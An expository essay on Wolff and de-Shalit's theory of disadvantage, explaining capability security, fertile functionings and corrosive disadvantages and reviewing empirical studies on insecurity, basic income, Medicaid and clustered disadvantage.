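# Fertile functionings, corrosive disadvantage and capability security

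## The capability approach and what Wolff and de-Shalit added

Capability security, fertile functionings and corrosive disadvantages are three ideas from the theory of social justice. They bear on how to help people whose lives are going badly when there is not enough money, staff or time to put everything right. A person has capability security when she can count on keeping what she can do or be. A fertile functioning is an achievement in one part of a life that tends to improve other parts, and a corrosive disadvantage is a lack that causes further lacks. Jonathan Wolff, a philosopher then at University College London, and Avner de-Shalit, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set out all three in *Disadvantage* (2007). The book revises an older theory, the capability approach, and is hard to follow without it.

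### Functionings and capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen proposed the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. Both thinkers judge how well a person's life is going by what she is able to do and be. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, having friends or being in work. A capability is her real freedom to achieve a functioning, whether or not she uses it.

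Sen's best-known illustration, which Nussbaum repeats in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), compares a person who is fasting with a person who is starving. Neither is eating, so their nutritional functioning is the same. But the fasting person could eat and the starving person could not, so their capabilities differ, and only the starving person needs the government to provide food.

Strictly, Sen defines a person's capability as "the alternative combinations of functionings that are feasible for her to achieve". A person may be able to do each of two things but unable to do them together. Wolff and de-Shalit (p. 64) give the example of someone who can afford a theatre ticket or a good meal but not both. If we write each possible evening as a pair, with a 1 or a 0 for the play and then a 1 or a 0 for the dinner, her capability set contains (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), but not (1,1). Anyone who asked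 separately whether she could see the play and whether she could eat well would get a yes to both, and would think her better off than she is.

Skills alone do not make a capability. A state may teach its citizens to argue about politics and then punish them for doing so. Nussbaum would say these citizens have the "internal" capability, the trained ability, but not the "combined" one, which also requires circumstances in which they can use it.

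Income is an incomplete measure of disadvantage because money is a means, and how far it goes depends on the person and her surroundings. Wolff and de-Shalit mention disabled people who spend much of an otherwise adequate income on equipment and paid help. Income also doesn't measure some wrongs. Nussbaum observes that a citizen whose government violates her religious freedom has a complaint even if she is comfortable and well fed.

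Satisfaction is also an unreliable measure, because people can be content with very little. Nussbaum's example is the schooling of children with severe cognitive disabilities. Many of them might be satisfied without it, yet she thinks a society that leaves their minds undeveloped fails to respect their dignity. Similarly, Wolff and de-Shalit report that poor people, when asked to list basic needs, tend to name fewer than better-off people do, apparently because they are used to less (page 184).

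Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare the quality of people's lives, and he has declined to fix a list of the ones that matter. Nussbaum lists ten, including life, bodily health, play and relations with other species, and she holds that a just state must bring every citizen up to an ample threshold on each. Wolff and de-Shalit took her list as their starting point.

### Leah

Their book opens, on pages 1 and 2, with a true story with the names changed. Leah grew up in a small town in the south of Israel, the youngest of five children of penniless immigrants from North Africa. Her religious family pressed her to marry at eighteen, and she never finished high school. When she did not conceive within a year, her husband left. A mystic told her that her name was unlucky, so she became Lucky, met a man the next day and accepted his proposal at once. He fled a few days after their daughter's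 birth. At twenty-one she was twice divorced with a small child. Her father took a second job guarding a supermarket entrance during the Palestinian uprising, when suicide bombers were killing guards at such entrances. He also insisted that she marry again. Her new husband, thirty years older and rumoured to be rich, turned out to have neither a job nor savings, and he moved in with her parents.

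The troubles in this story compound one another. Without schooling, Leah has few employable skills, which keeps her poor. Poverty and the family's shame push her into marriages she has little chance to consider, and one of them adds another dependant to the household. Her father risks his life trying to relieve the poverty. By the end she is so low and so poor that she says she cannot look after her daughter.

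More money would help Leah buy better food and clothes, and she might enrol in college. But her father might forbid college, as Wolff and de-Shalit point out on pages 4 and 5, and defying him might mean leaving home and losing the only people she has. Even with a qualification, she could face employers who discriminate. In a paper on disability, Wolff traces a person's opportunities to internal resources such as talents, external resources such as money and property, and the surrounding social and material structure. A cash payment changes only Leah's external resources, but much of what holds her back lies in the structure.

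In chapter 1, Wolff and de-Shalit argue that the things that matter in a life cannot all be measured on a single scale. If they could, and money could make good at least some losses, then enough money could make good any loss. But some losses cannot be made good with money. Their main example is a society that finds it cheaper to pay disabled people to stay at home than to adapt workplaces. To make the case harder for themselves, they suppose that the disabled people prefer the cash. They think something has still gone wrong, because the payment does not supply colleagues, skills or the knowledge that one contributes to other people's lives. Wolff told Berges (2006), in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff*, that children who grow up in British orphanages very rarely reach university, and that paying them compensation seems the wrong way to improve matters.

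An opponent will say that if disabled people prefer the money and taxpayers pay less, everyone is better off. Wolff and de-Shalit answer that this measures being better off by preference satisfaction, which is the point in dispute. They also accept that a determined opponent may not share their reaction to such cases, so the philosophical argument ends close to a stalemate. Leah's case doesn't depend on resolving it, because a cheque will not override her father's decisions whether or not all goods are comparable.

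### From capability to genuine opportunity

Wolff and de-Shalit define disadvantage as "a lack of genuine opportunity for secure functioning" (p. 9). They take the idea of functionings from Sen and Nussbaum. They add "secure" because they think a person's prospects of keeping a functioning matter as well as her present level, and they regard this as their main revision. They also replace Sen and Nussbaum's term "capability" with "genuine opportunity", and argue for this change in chapter 4 (pp. 74–76).

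Wolff and de-Shalit object that "capability" is too vague to guide policy. Short of force, a government can hardly ever guarantee a functioning. Even if it makes school compulsory, some children will still leave unable to read. It can almost never offer more than an opportunity, which means the person gets the good if she does something first, so it matters what she has to do. Wolff and de-Shalit imagine several countries in which citizens can acquire land. In one, they need only register at an office. In another, they must work a plot through a long and exhausting process before it is theirs. In a third, they must save up and buy at the market price. People in all of these countries are able, in some sense, to own land, so the word "capability" doesn't distinguish between the countries. Wolff made the same point to Berges, saying that the condition might be raising a hand, or it might be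 changing one's diet, job and social life.

Wolff and de-Shalit therefore ask whether it is reasonable to expect a person to do what the opportunity requires. Their example is an unemployed single mother without savings who turns down a badly paid full-time job some distance away, because she wants to take her children to school and be with them in the holidays. She has a formal opportunity to earn a living, but it is genuine only if she can reasonably bear the sacrifices and risks of using it, especially the harm to her other functionings. The job would threaten her emotional well-being, her ability to care for others and perhaps her health, so they see a strong case for supporting her. They would also weigh how well off she already is, the burden her refusal places on other people, and any special duties or excuses she has.

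They think two simpler rules fail. Always holding people responsible for their own choices is too harsh, because the mother would get nothing. Never holding people with below-average opportunities responsible is too lenient, because it would excuse a poor man who suspected he had left a candle burning beside a pile of newspapers, could not be bothered to look, and burned down his neighbours' homes. One could try to fix the harsh rule by asking whether each choice was truly free, but they call that question a "metaphysical swamp", and no benefits office could settle it.

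"Reasonable" is imprecise, and Wolff and de-Shalit leave its details to democratic politics, so some of the vagueness they complained of now lies in that word. The change still helps, because an official who has to say whether an opportunity is genuine must identify what a person would have to endure or give up to take it. Burdens such as a long commute or the loss of a family's support can be investigated. Leah, for example, could formally go to college, but she might lose her home if she did.

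Wolff and de-Shalit also doubt that a theory of capabilities should be built on the case of the person who fasts. Affluent people who endanger their health by fasting are rare, and what someone could have done is far harder to observe than what she does. Their practical rule, at the end of chapter 4, is that the state should normally go by the secure functionings people actually have. It should treat someone as doing better than she is only where she has unreasonably turned down a genuine opportunity. Wolff reasonably presents all this as a friendly amendment to Sen and Nussbaum.

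### The interviews

That leaves the question of which functionings matter most. Moral philosophers often work by "reflective equilibrium", adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until the two fit. Usually both are the philosopher's own. Wolff and de-Shalit thought this risky, since philosophers are unrepresentative of people in general and few of them know much about being poor. They consulted two kinds of expert: people who provide services, such as social workers, doctors and lawyers, and people who receive them, including some who had been homeless or out of work. They describe these conversations as joint learning (pp. 11–12). They asked for reasons as well as opinions, explained their own theory, and revised it in response to what they heard.

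According to Appendix 1, Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed thirty-eight adults between July 2004 and January 2005, about two-thirds of them in Israel and the rest in England. About sixty more interviews followed in Israel a year later, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the total as 98. Interviewees first named, without prompting, the functionings they thought basic. Then they commented on a card with fourteen entries. Ten were Nussbaum's, and Wolff and de-Shalit had added doing good to others, living within the law and understanding the law. They included the last entry, "complete independence", partly to catch people who would agree with everything. Most people rejected it or argued with it, which suggests that they were thinking about the other entries. Several interviewees kept returning to how helpless people are when they cannot speak the local language, so Wolff and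 de-Shalit added being able to communicate to the list.

When each person had to pick only three entries, six stood out across the group, and page 119 gives them as the most important:

- life, meaning a life of normal length;
- bodily health, which includes food and shelter;
- bodily integrity, which covers safety from assault and freedom to move about;
- affiliation, that is, having friends, supportive social ties and a sense of belonging and being respected;
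- control over one's environment, including a say in politics and a fair chance to hold property and find work;
- sense, imagination and thought, which depend on education.

Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for their list. They chose their interviewees and had to fit many answers into their own categories, for instance by putting a wish for a home under control over one's environment. Almost everyone mentioned bodily health, but the disabled interviewees did not, because they thought one can live a good life without being able to move freely. The second round looks like a check on the first, but a rather weak one, because about forty of its sixty participants were social work students who wrote their answers after a ninety-minute discussion of the research. The list is best taken as a considered starting point, and Wolff and de-Shalit say they would welcome a larger study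 that changed it.

### Three ideas

**Capability security** is Nussbaum's name for what Wolff and de-Shalit call secure functioning, which means being able to count on keeping what one can do or be. A casual worker who might lose her job any day is worse off than a colleague with the same pay and a permanent contract, even if she is never unemployed.

A **corrosive disadvantage** causes further disadvantages in other areas of life. De-Shalit and Wolff (2013) give drug addiction and homelessness as examples in *On Fertile Functionings*, with uncontrollable debt as a possible third. Corrosion is a stronger claim than clustering, their word for several disadvantages falling on the same people for whatever reason, because it requires one disadvantage to cause others.

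**A fertile functioning** is one whose secure presence tends to improve other functionings. Affiliation is their leading candidate.

Nussbaum adopted all three ideas in 2011, with reservations, chiefly about whether the benefits come from a functioning or from the capability behind it. The ideas fill a gap in her own theory, which leaves open which capabilities to secure first. She holds that people have a claim to all ten, and that having plenty of one cannot make up for lacking another, but a town council with one budget cannot secure all ten for everybody in a year.

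## How to judge whether a functioning is secure

A council that counts who is housed, fed and in work today will miss the people who may lose a home or a job next month. Chapter 3 of Wolff and de-Shalit's *Disadvantage* is about these people, and it begins with two cases taken from Sen. In the Sundarban forest, at the southern edge of Bangladesh and West Bengal, very poor people live by collecting wild honey, and tigers kill fifty or more of them every year. The other case is Kedra Mia, a Muslim day labourer in Dhaka. During violence between Hindus and Muslims, he went to look for work in a Hindu neighbourhood, knowing the danger, because his family would otherwise have starved. Attackers knifed him in the street and he died.

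Wolff and de-Shalit observe (p. 65) that without the tigers and the knives, nothing would distinguish these collectors from hundreds of millions of other people. The danger affects those who come home safely as well as those who don't, and a record of how well each of them ate last year would not show it.

Many risks, such as those of starting a relationship or having a child, are part of an ordinary life and are not disadvantages. Wolff and de-Shalit count a risk as a disadvantage only when the person takes it involuntarily (p. 66), meaning that she has no reasonable alternative. A honey collector who could stay out of the forest still takes its risks involuntarily if his family would otherwise have nothing to eat. They are also concerned mainly with risks that some people in a society face and others do not. *Disability Among Equals* (Wolff 2004), an earlier statement of the argument, describes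 security as the "absence of exceptional risk". An official would do well to settle both points first. A danger that everyone shares, such as a war, makes everyone worse off, but it calls for general measures and does not show which households need help more than others.

### Which functionings are at risk

Sometimes only one functioning is at risk. An adjunct professor on short contracts lacks security of employment, and a person who sleeps on the street lacks bodily security, because someone may attack him on any night. Wolff takes a less obvious example from the philosopher Anita Silvers. When Microsoft moved from DOS to Windows, many visually impaired people could no longer work, because their screen readers did not run on the new system. They had been vulnerable to such a change for years, perhaps without anyone noticing. People whose work depends on an AI service that its owner can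 withdraw are similarly vulnerable now.

Other risks spread from one functioning to another. A worker who buys food with her wages may go hungry if she loses her job, so a risk to her job is also a risk to her nutrition. Wolff and de-Shalit call this cross-category risk (p. 70).

In inverse cross-category risk, a person creates the new danger herself by trying to protect something else. The honey collectors do this when they risk their lives to feed their families. A Bedouin community in the Negev desert did it too, after sewage and chemical waste from settlements and industries near Hebron began to run into a gorge beside their tents and polluted their wells. To keep away from the gorge, their children walked to school along a dangerous road. Moving would have meant giving up a place that was part of their identity, and most of the land around them was closed to civilians or belonged to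 others, so they stayed and accepted the risks to their health and their children. A group of law students later sued the state on their behalf in Israel's Supreme Court and won.

The chapter's best-documented example is about food (p. 71). An Israeli research institute reported that during an economic crisis in 2002–3, one family in five could not guarantee its children proper nutrition. Most of these families did not go hungry, but they bought rice and pasta instead of more expensive food, and got 55 per cent of the calcium and 65 per cent of the protein that better-off people ate. To pay for even this diet, 24 per cent of families gave up other basics such as medical supplies or a continuous supply of electricity, and many stopped paying their mortgages. Diabetes was more than twice as common among families who ate more carbohydrate, though the crisis cannot have caused all of this difference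 in a single year.

Wolff and de-Shalit back this up with figures on household spending in 2001. Families on income support spent 62 per cent of their income on food, housing and clothes, compared with 47 per cent for the average family, and about half as much as the general public on health. These figures are weaker evidence, since poor families spend less on nearly everything. Their suggestion that poorer people in England and Wales die more often in car accidents because they drive older cars is also weaker evidence, since they offer it as a presumption.

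Inverse cross-category risk is the easiest kind to overlook, because the functioning a person has protected looks fine. The Israeli children had eaten, so a check on their meals would have missed that their households were short of medicine and electricity. An official therefore has to ask what a household gave up to protect a functioning, and should be slow to treat each shortage on its own, since a family that skips its medicines to pay for food may not need a better clinic.

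### What the risk already costs

In a hypothetical case, a landlord can evict a tenant at a month's notice. Wolff and de-Shalit list six ways such a risk can harm a person (pp. 68–69), and only one requires the eviction to happen.

The obvious harm is that she may lose her home. While she waits, she worries, which is bad for her emotional well-being and may in time affect her health and her capacity to enjoy anything. Her worry may be out of proportion to the risk. Many people fear nuclear power stations more than the radon from the granite under their houses, although the radon may be more dangerous. Wolff and de-Shalit decline to say whether such fears are irrational. But most feared events never happen, and people can feel the fear every day, so they think anxiety may often be the most important part of insecurity.

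She may also take precautions. Some lower the chance of the event or the harm it would do. Wolff and de-Shalit mention people who fear attack in the street and pay for taxis or stay at home, and the tenant might put up with a broken boiler so as not to annoy her landlord. Others make the event easier to cope with if it happens. Insurance is the standard example, but she might also take a second job to build up savings, which would leave her less time with her children. Leah's father did something like this when he went to guard the supermarket.

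Insecurity can also show in the plans a person puts off. Wolff and de-Shalit call this "planning blight", a term from town planning. While a new road is under consideration, nobody can sell a house along its route, because no buyer wants to bear the risk. A tenant who may have to leave might similarly put off marriage or a child, which can be a sensible response to uncertainty. In the extreme case, which they call a paralysis of the will, a person who has met uncertainty in many parts of her life stops planning even where planning would make sense. The two conditions probably need different remedies, since a longer lease should end the tenant's planning blight at once but may do little for someone who has come to believe that nothing she decides will make a difference.

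These burdens can't simply be added together, because people accept some of them to reduce others. A woman who never goes out after dark has very little risk of being assaulted outside at night. A measure based only on the probability of harm would count her as secure, even though she gives up her evenings out to stay safe. Wolff and de-Shalit account for this in their summary (p. 72), where a person's prospects depend on both her chance of keeping a functioning and what she must sacrifice for that chance.

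Most of the six harms weigh more on people who are already doing badly. Someone with two friends loses far more when one emigrates than someone with twenty, and flu mostly kills people who were already ill. People with little are also more likely to gamble in the hope of improving things, so an official with limited time should look for insecurity among them first.

Wolff imagines a honey collector who never learns about the tigers and lives to old age. He feels no fear, takes no precautions, and is never harmed. Wolff believes this man is still disadvantaged, but concedes that it is hard to find arguments either way. A government doesn't need to settle the question to make policy. Nobody can tell in advance which collectors will be lucky, so protecting the unlucky ones requires reducing the danger for all of them.

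### Height and width

Wolff and de-Shalit reject the idea of combining a person's level of functioning and her chance of keeping it into a single number (p. 73). The number would come from multiplying the two, much as decision theorists multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability. Precise probabilities are rarely available, and even where they are, a single figure does not distinguish a person with a high but insecure income from one with a lower, safer income. They also want to leave open, at this stage, whether there is a definite answer to which of the two is better off.

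They propose a bar chart instead, with one bar for each functioning. The bar's height shows the person's level compared with others in her society, and its width shows her power to stay at that level if she tries. Average risk gives a bar of average width. In employment, a casual labourer has a thin bar, an employee of a medium-sized company perhaps an average one, and a tenured professor a very wide one. They intend the chart to be schematic, since the widths can usually only be estimated roughly.

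In an invented example, Ana earns 2,000 a month, with a 60 per cent chance of keeping that wage through the coming year and a 40 per cent chance of dropping to 500. Ben earns 1,400 and is certain to keep it. Ana's expected income is 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 1,400, the same as Ben's. A landlord offers each of them a year's lease at 600 a month. Ben can sign knowing he will be able to pay. Ana finds the rent easier to pay today than Ben does, but there is a 40 per cent chance that it will exceed her whole income.

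Wolff and de-Shalit recognize that some risks threaten more serious harm than others (p. 66), but the two dimensions of a bar on their chart don't show how serious the harm would be. If Ana's bad outcome were 1,200 instead of 500, her bar would look the same, yet she could sign the lease. It would be sensible to write beside each bar what the person would be left with in the bad outcome. The bars might also stay the same width in a recession that made everybody's job less safe, because Wolff and de-Shalit set the widths by comparison with the rest of society.

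An economist has a better objection, which is that the mistake was to average money, because losing 900 hurts more than gaining 900 helps. Suppose that the value of an income to a person is its square root, a common way of representing dislike of risk. Ana's expected utility is then 0.6 × √2,000 + 0.4 × √500, or about 35.8, which is lower than Ben's √1,400, or about 37.4. Ana's prospects are worth as much to her as a guaranteed 1,280 a month, so her insecurity costs her 120 a month. Wolff and de-Shalit don't discuss this reply on page 73, where their example is about expected income, but it does answer their complaint as they state it, because the single figure no longer treats the two workers alike.

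The economist can go further with a textbook argument included in IZA World of Labor's review article *Health effects of job insecurity*. If workers could choose how much insecurity to accept, the cautious majority would avoid insecure jobs, and employers would have to pay extra to fill them. Ana's 2,000 might then include fair compensation for the risk. But this argument assumes that workers can choose. Insecurity rises with unemployment, which is when workers have least choice, and Wolff and de-Shalit are talking about people who have no reasonable alternative.

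They could reply that the 1,280 depends on using a square root. With a logarithm it falls to about 1,149, and someone has to decide which curve is right. But any measure involves decisions like that. A stronger reply is that the calculation leaves out costs Ana bears even if all goes well. In the 60 per cent of cases where she keeps her job, it counts the full value of 2,000 a month, although she has spent the year worrying and without a lease. An economist can add these costs to the outcomes but must first identify them, which is the purpose of the six costs. The economist must also let the value of an outcome depend on how likely it was, which standard expected utility theory does not allow.

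The best reply is that a single number combining level and security does not show what kind of help a person needs. Suppose Ana and Ben have a third colleague, Cara, who is certain to earn 1,280. By the square-root measure, she and Ana are equally badly off. But Cara needs higher pay, whereas Ana needs a longer notice period or insurance against unemployment. An official who sees only the figure 1,280 cannot tell which kind of help to provide, so level and security have to be recorded separately, whatever utility function is used.

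The economist's utility function always gives a ranking, which a council needs when it has money for only one more household. Two bars of different shapes give a ranking only if one is both taller and wider. Using the function for this purpose does no harm, so long as the official can still see the figures that went into it.

### Vasanti's two loans

Who can take a functioning away may matter more than how likely its loss is. Nussbaum's example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband. Her brothers lent her money, which gave her a range of opportunities for health and work, but they could call in the loan or turn her out of the house whenever they liked. Later she borrowed from SEWA, an association of self-employed women. This loan gave her the same opportunities, and she could count on them because she could make the payments as long as she worked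 regularly. She could even build up some savings.

Nussbaum thinks security is partly a matter of how people feel, since constant fear damages emotional health, but she insists that it is also objective. A government that "bewitches people into believing they are secure" has not made them so. A reassuring campaign might relieve a tenant's anxiety and even persuade her to start planning again, but leave her in more danger than before because she would stop taking precautions. An official therefore has to check the terms of her lease as well as ask whether she feels secure. Nussbaum would ask of each capability how well it is protected from the whims of the market and from power politics. A constitution that is hard to amend can help, but only where people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

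The contrast between the loans is close to an idea of the political philosopher Philip Pettit. He holds that a person is unfree when somebody else has arbitrary power over her, meaning that he can interfere in her life as he pleases without having to consider her interests. She is unfree even if he never uses this power, just as a slave is still a slave when a kind master never interferes. Vasanti's brothers had this sort of power over her, and it would have weighed on her dealings with them however devoted they were.

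Pettit's freedom differs from capability security. If the chance that the brothers would ever recall the loan were one in a thousand, Vasanti's bar on Wolff and de-Shalit's chart would be wide, yet by Pettit's standard she would still be subject to them. The honey collectors are in the opposite position, since a tiger threatens their lives without dominating them. An official should therefore ask how likely a loss is and, separately, whether anyone could cause it at will. The SEWA loan was not perfectly safe either, because it was dependable only as long as Vasanti could work, and illness could have stopped her.

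### What happens when security changes

If chapter 3 is right about the harm insecurity does, people whose prospects become safer should worry less and plan more, even if what they have today stays the same. That is hard to test, because security and income usually rise together. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in rural Kenya that comes close to separating them. The researchers randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups, and the charity GiveDirectly, which has two of the researchers as unpaid directors, made the payments. In 44 villages, every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day, in monthly instalments, for twelve years. In another 80, the payments were identical but would stop after two years. Adults in 71 villages got a one-off sum of about $500, and 100 villages got nothing.

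The main surveys began in October 2019, shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then households in both monthly groups had received almost exactly the same amount, about $1,935, but they differed in what they expected to receive next.

People with the longer promise seem to have planned more ambitiously. Villages without payments averaged 73 enterprises, the villages with the long promise had 9.9 more, and the two-year villages had 3.4 more. Revenues were 41 per cent higher with the long promise and 15 per cent higher with the short one. The gap in the number of enterprises could still be chance, since a gap that large would turn up about one time in eight even if the length of the promise made no difference. The evidence on wages is firmer. Households with the long promise earned less from working for others than the comparison group, while those with the short promise earned more,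 and this difference is very unlikely to be chance. The long-promise households were moving from wage labour into their own businesses.

They also paid much more into savings clubs, where members contribute regularly and take turns to collect the pot. Their contributions were $192 a year above the comparison group's, while the two-year group's were $22 above. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because it comes from a phone survey in late 2022 that covered the preceding three years. For most of that time they were still receiving money and the two-year group was not.

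The experiment gives the theory less support on anxiety. In the villages without payments, 47 per cent of respondents had scores that put them at risk of depression. The share was 8 points lower with the long promise and 7 points lower with the short one, which is no real difference. Perhaps the two-year group had not yet begun to worry about the payments ending. Among households with the one-off sum, the share was only 4 points lower, although their villages gained the most enterprises, 14.7 on average. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that these people knew they had already taken their risks and had nothing further to fall back on.

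The comparison is not a pure test of security. A promise of twelve years is worth far more money than a promise of two, and the two-year group faced a known end date, whereas Ana faces a gamble. The economists can also explain the business results without assuming any special taste for security. They model households that have an ordinary utility function, cannot borrow, and lose money when they save. Starting a business requires a large payment up front. If that payment is $2,900, the simulated households with the twelve-year promise save up and invest, while the two-year households don't, because their extra income would run out too soon. At $1,450 everyone invests. So a utility function can generate something very like planning blight, but only in a model that follows a household month by month, not in a calculation that just takes the square root of Ana's wage.

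Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic*, found that villagers in the programme were doing modestly better than others on hunger, sickness and depression, but had lost the extra income from their new businesses. The transfers had helped people into work that paid well but was insecure.

Health insurance is a more direct test because its purpose is to protect people against a loss. In 2008 Oregon had a limited number of new places in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, and drew names from a waiting list to decide who could apply. In *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, Finkelstein, Taubman, Wright and colleagues (2011) estimated that winning the draw raised insurance coverage by about 25 percentage points after a year.

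*The Oregon experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and Allen, 2013) compared 6,387 adults selected in a Medicaid lottery with 5,842 who were not selected, about two years after the draw. Medicaid did not significantly improve blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. But it almost eliminated catastrophic medical bills, and it cut the share of people who screened positive for depression by about 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 16.7). The 9-point estimate is for people who got insurance because of the lottery. The raw gap between all the winners and all the losers would have been nearer two points.

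These results roughly fit the argument of chapter 3. Protection against ruinous bills improved people's finances and their state of mind, while their measured physical health stayed about the same. The results don't prove that people's state of mind improved because they worried less. People with Medicaid also saw doctors more often, and some may have recovered because a doctor treated their depression.

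Insecure jobs are not assigned at random, so it is harder to establish cause in the case of work. In pooled cohort and case-control studies from the past three decades, workers in insecure jobs had 1.64 times the usual risk of suicide or attempted suicide, with a confidence interval from 1.36 to 1.96. For people who had lost a job the figure was 2.27, with a much wider interval, from 1.12 to 4.61. If these estimates are roughly right, the threat of losing a job causes a good part of the harm that losing it does, which fits Wolff and de-Shalit's view of anxiety.

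Comparisons between people in secure and insecure jobs may mislead, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Mikucka, Arránz Becker and Wolf (2025), in *Short- and long-term health effects of job insecurity*, compare each of 12,624 Germans with the same person in other years. This removes the effect of lasting differences, such as a gloomy temperament, but cannot by itself rule out that someone fell ill first and began to fear for her job as a result. *Reciprocal longitudinal associations between job insecurity and depressive symptoms* followed Swedish workers from 2010 to 2020 and found small to medium effects. Insecurity was more closely tied to later depression among younger workers than among older ones. Among older workers, depressive symptoms predicted later insecurity more strongly than insecurity predicted later depression, so an official assessing a depressed older worker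 who may lose his job cannot assume that the job made him ill.

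## How to find disadvantages that cause others

When two disadvantages often affect the same people, as with the depressed older worker who may lose his job, an official can't tell from that alone which one to treat. Wolff and de-Shalit propose that she first find out which disadvantages occur together, then follow the people who have them over time to see which tend to come first, and only then test whether one causes another (pp. 120–121).

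### From a cluster to a cause

Suppose a council surveys 1,000 households and finds that 200 have debts they cannot manage and 150 have a seriously ill member. If debt and illness were unrelated, about 30 households would have both. In fact 90 do, so the two cluster. When the council surveys the households again a year later, 22 of the 110 that had debts but no illness now have a seriously ill member (one in five), compared with 37 of the 740 that had neither (one in twenty).

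Debt could make people ill if, for example, a family skipped its medicines to keep up the repayments, which would be a case of inverse cross-category risk. But Wolff and de-Shalit give reasons not to assume this (pp. 136–138). Debt and illness may have a common cause. If a factory closed shortly before the survey, its workers could have fallen behind with their bills within weeks and become ill some months later. Debt would come first in the records without having harmed anyone's health. Illness may also lead to debt. Someone who is gradually falling ill may work fewer hours and borrow money long before a doctor diagnoses the illness.

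They also worry that researchers' theories shape their results. The council found a link between debt and illness partly because somebody thought debt was worth asking about, and perhaps nobody asked about damp. Theory also affects which differences between households a researcher adjusts for. Suppose that people in debt sleep badly. A researcher who thinks that debt ruins sleep, and that poor sleep ruins health, will not adjust for sleep, because it is how debt harms health. A colleague who thinks that bad sleepers manage their money badly will adjust for it, and much of the apparent effect of debt will disappear, so the two will give the council different advice from the same data.

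If the council used a lottery to choose which households' debts to cancel, it could rule out the common cause and the reverse causation, because a lottery does not depend on anyone's health or job. A lottery helps less with the worry about theory, because researchers still choose what to measure. They can at least preregister their outcomes by publishing the list before they see the data, so that they cannot later promote whichever outcome happened to change.

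### Following people over time

Councils can rarely assign help at random, so it matters how much officials can learn by following people over time. Binder and Coad tried to find out in *Disentangling the Circularity in Sen's Capability Approach*, using 1991 to 2006 data from a British survey that interviewed the same adults every year. They tracked yearly changes in mental well-being, health and household income, and used food spending and the number of cars as rough measures of being nourished and moving about freely. They also had data on housing and social relations for about half the period.

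They then ran a separate regression for each item. The one for health, for example, predicts this year's change in health from the changes in every item, including health, over the previous two years. Working with changes removes lasting differences between people, as in the German study of job insecurity. This technique, called vector autoregression, is useful here because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which items are causes and which are effects.

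Changes in mental well-being preceded changes in the other items most often. When well-being rose, health, income, food spending and car ownership tended to rise afterwards, and the link with health held in every version of the model. That link is small. On Binder and Coad's coefficients, a rise in well-being of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's yearly changes typically vary) preceded an improvement in health of less than a twentieth of a standard deviation. Housing and social relations were largely unconnected to the other items, though better social relations were followed by somewhat better mental well-being, but only among women. Rises in income preceded more food spending and more cars, but also slightly worse health and lower well-being. People may get used to having more money, which would account for the lower well-being, but Binder and Coad have no good explanation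 for the health result.

They do not claim to have found causes. A divorce or a redundancy is not a fixed trait, so it could still lower several functionings one after another. Early choices about measures can also produce a finding. The well-being questionnaire covers distress as well as happiness, so it overlaps with health, and this overlap may explain part of the link between the two. Housing may appear isolated from the other functionings only because most British homes were already adequate, or because this part of the analysis had about a quarter as many observations.

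A regression of this kind is also limited as a way to find corrosive disadvantages, because it fits a single number to both rises and falls. If a gain in well-being goes with slightly better health a year later, the regression assumes that an equal loss goes with equally worse health. It could not reveal a disadvantage that causes others when people acquire it but brings no benefits when they lose it, and Wolff and de-Shalit think such disadvantages exist.

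### Removing a cause and undoing its effects

Wolff and de-Shalit deny that having something must be fertile if lacking it is corrosive (p. 134). Constant fear of assault is corrosive, since someone who is afraid to leave home may lose friends, exercise and work. But most people live without that fear, and its absence does not bring them friends or jobs. Conversely, a sense of humour can help a person make friends and get through bad times, but people who lack one mostly manage well enough.

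The labels "corrosive" and "fertile" are naturally read as making different comparisons. When we call fear corrosive, we compare frightened people with people in an ordinary situation, whereas when we call humour fertile, we compare funny people with that same ordinary group. The difference matters because something can have a large effect below the ordinary level and hardly any above it, or the other way round. Within any single comparison, though, the two labels describe the same fact, since if fear makes a life worse than it would otherwise be, being free of fear makes it better than it would be with the fear.

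Another asymmetry develops over time, whichever comparison is used. One disadvantage can cause another that persists after the first is removed. In Wolff and de-Shalit's example, parental abuse leads to an addiction that comes to sustain itself, so ending the abuse will not end the addiction.

An official who has correctly identified a cause still does not know whether removing it will help the people it has already harmed. If abuse has led to addiction, for example, she may have to treat the addiction directly and act against the abuse to protect children who are not yet addicted. Similarly, a trial that removes a long-standing disadvantage shows whether this helps the people who had it. If it doesn't help, the disadvantage may have been harmless or may already have done its damage, and the trial cannot show which.

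### Low income

Wolff and de-Shalit were cautious about calling low income a corrosive disadvantage, even though it clusters with many other disadvantages. This was partly because of the American sociologist Susan Mayer, who estimated that doubling the income of poor families would cut their children's school dropout rate only from 17.3 to 16.1 per cent (p. 149), preventing about one dropout in fourteen.

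*What Money Can't Buy* (Mayer, 1997) attributes the link between parents' income and children's outcomes to a common cause. Employers pay for skill, reliability and good health, which also help people bring up children, so the children of better-paid parents do better partly for reasons other than the pay. One of Mayer's tests uses income that a family received only after the outcome she was studying. That later income cannot have kept a child in school, so if it predicts who stayed, it must reflect something else about the parents.

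Wolff and de-Shalit conclude from this that money worries are corrosive, but that more money is not necessarily fertile. Their reading is compatible with Mayer's figures but goes beyond them, because she measured income, not worry, and had to rely on statistical adjustment to separate the effect of money from the effect of the parents themselves.

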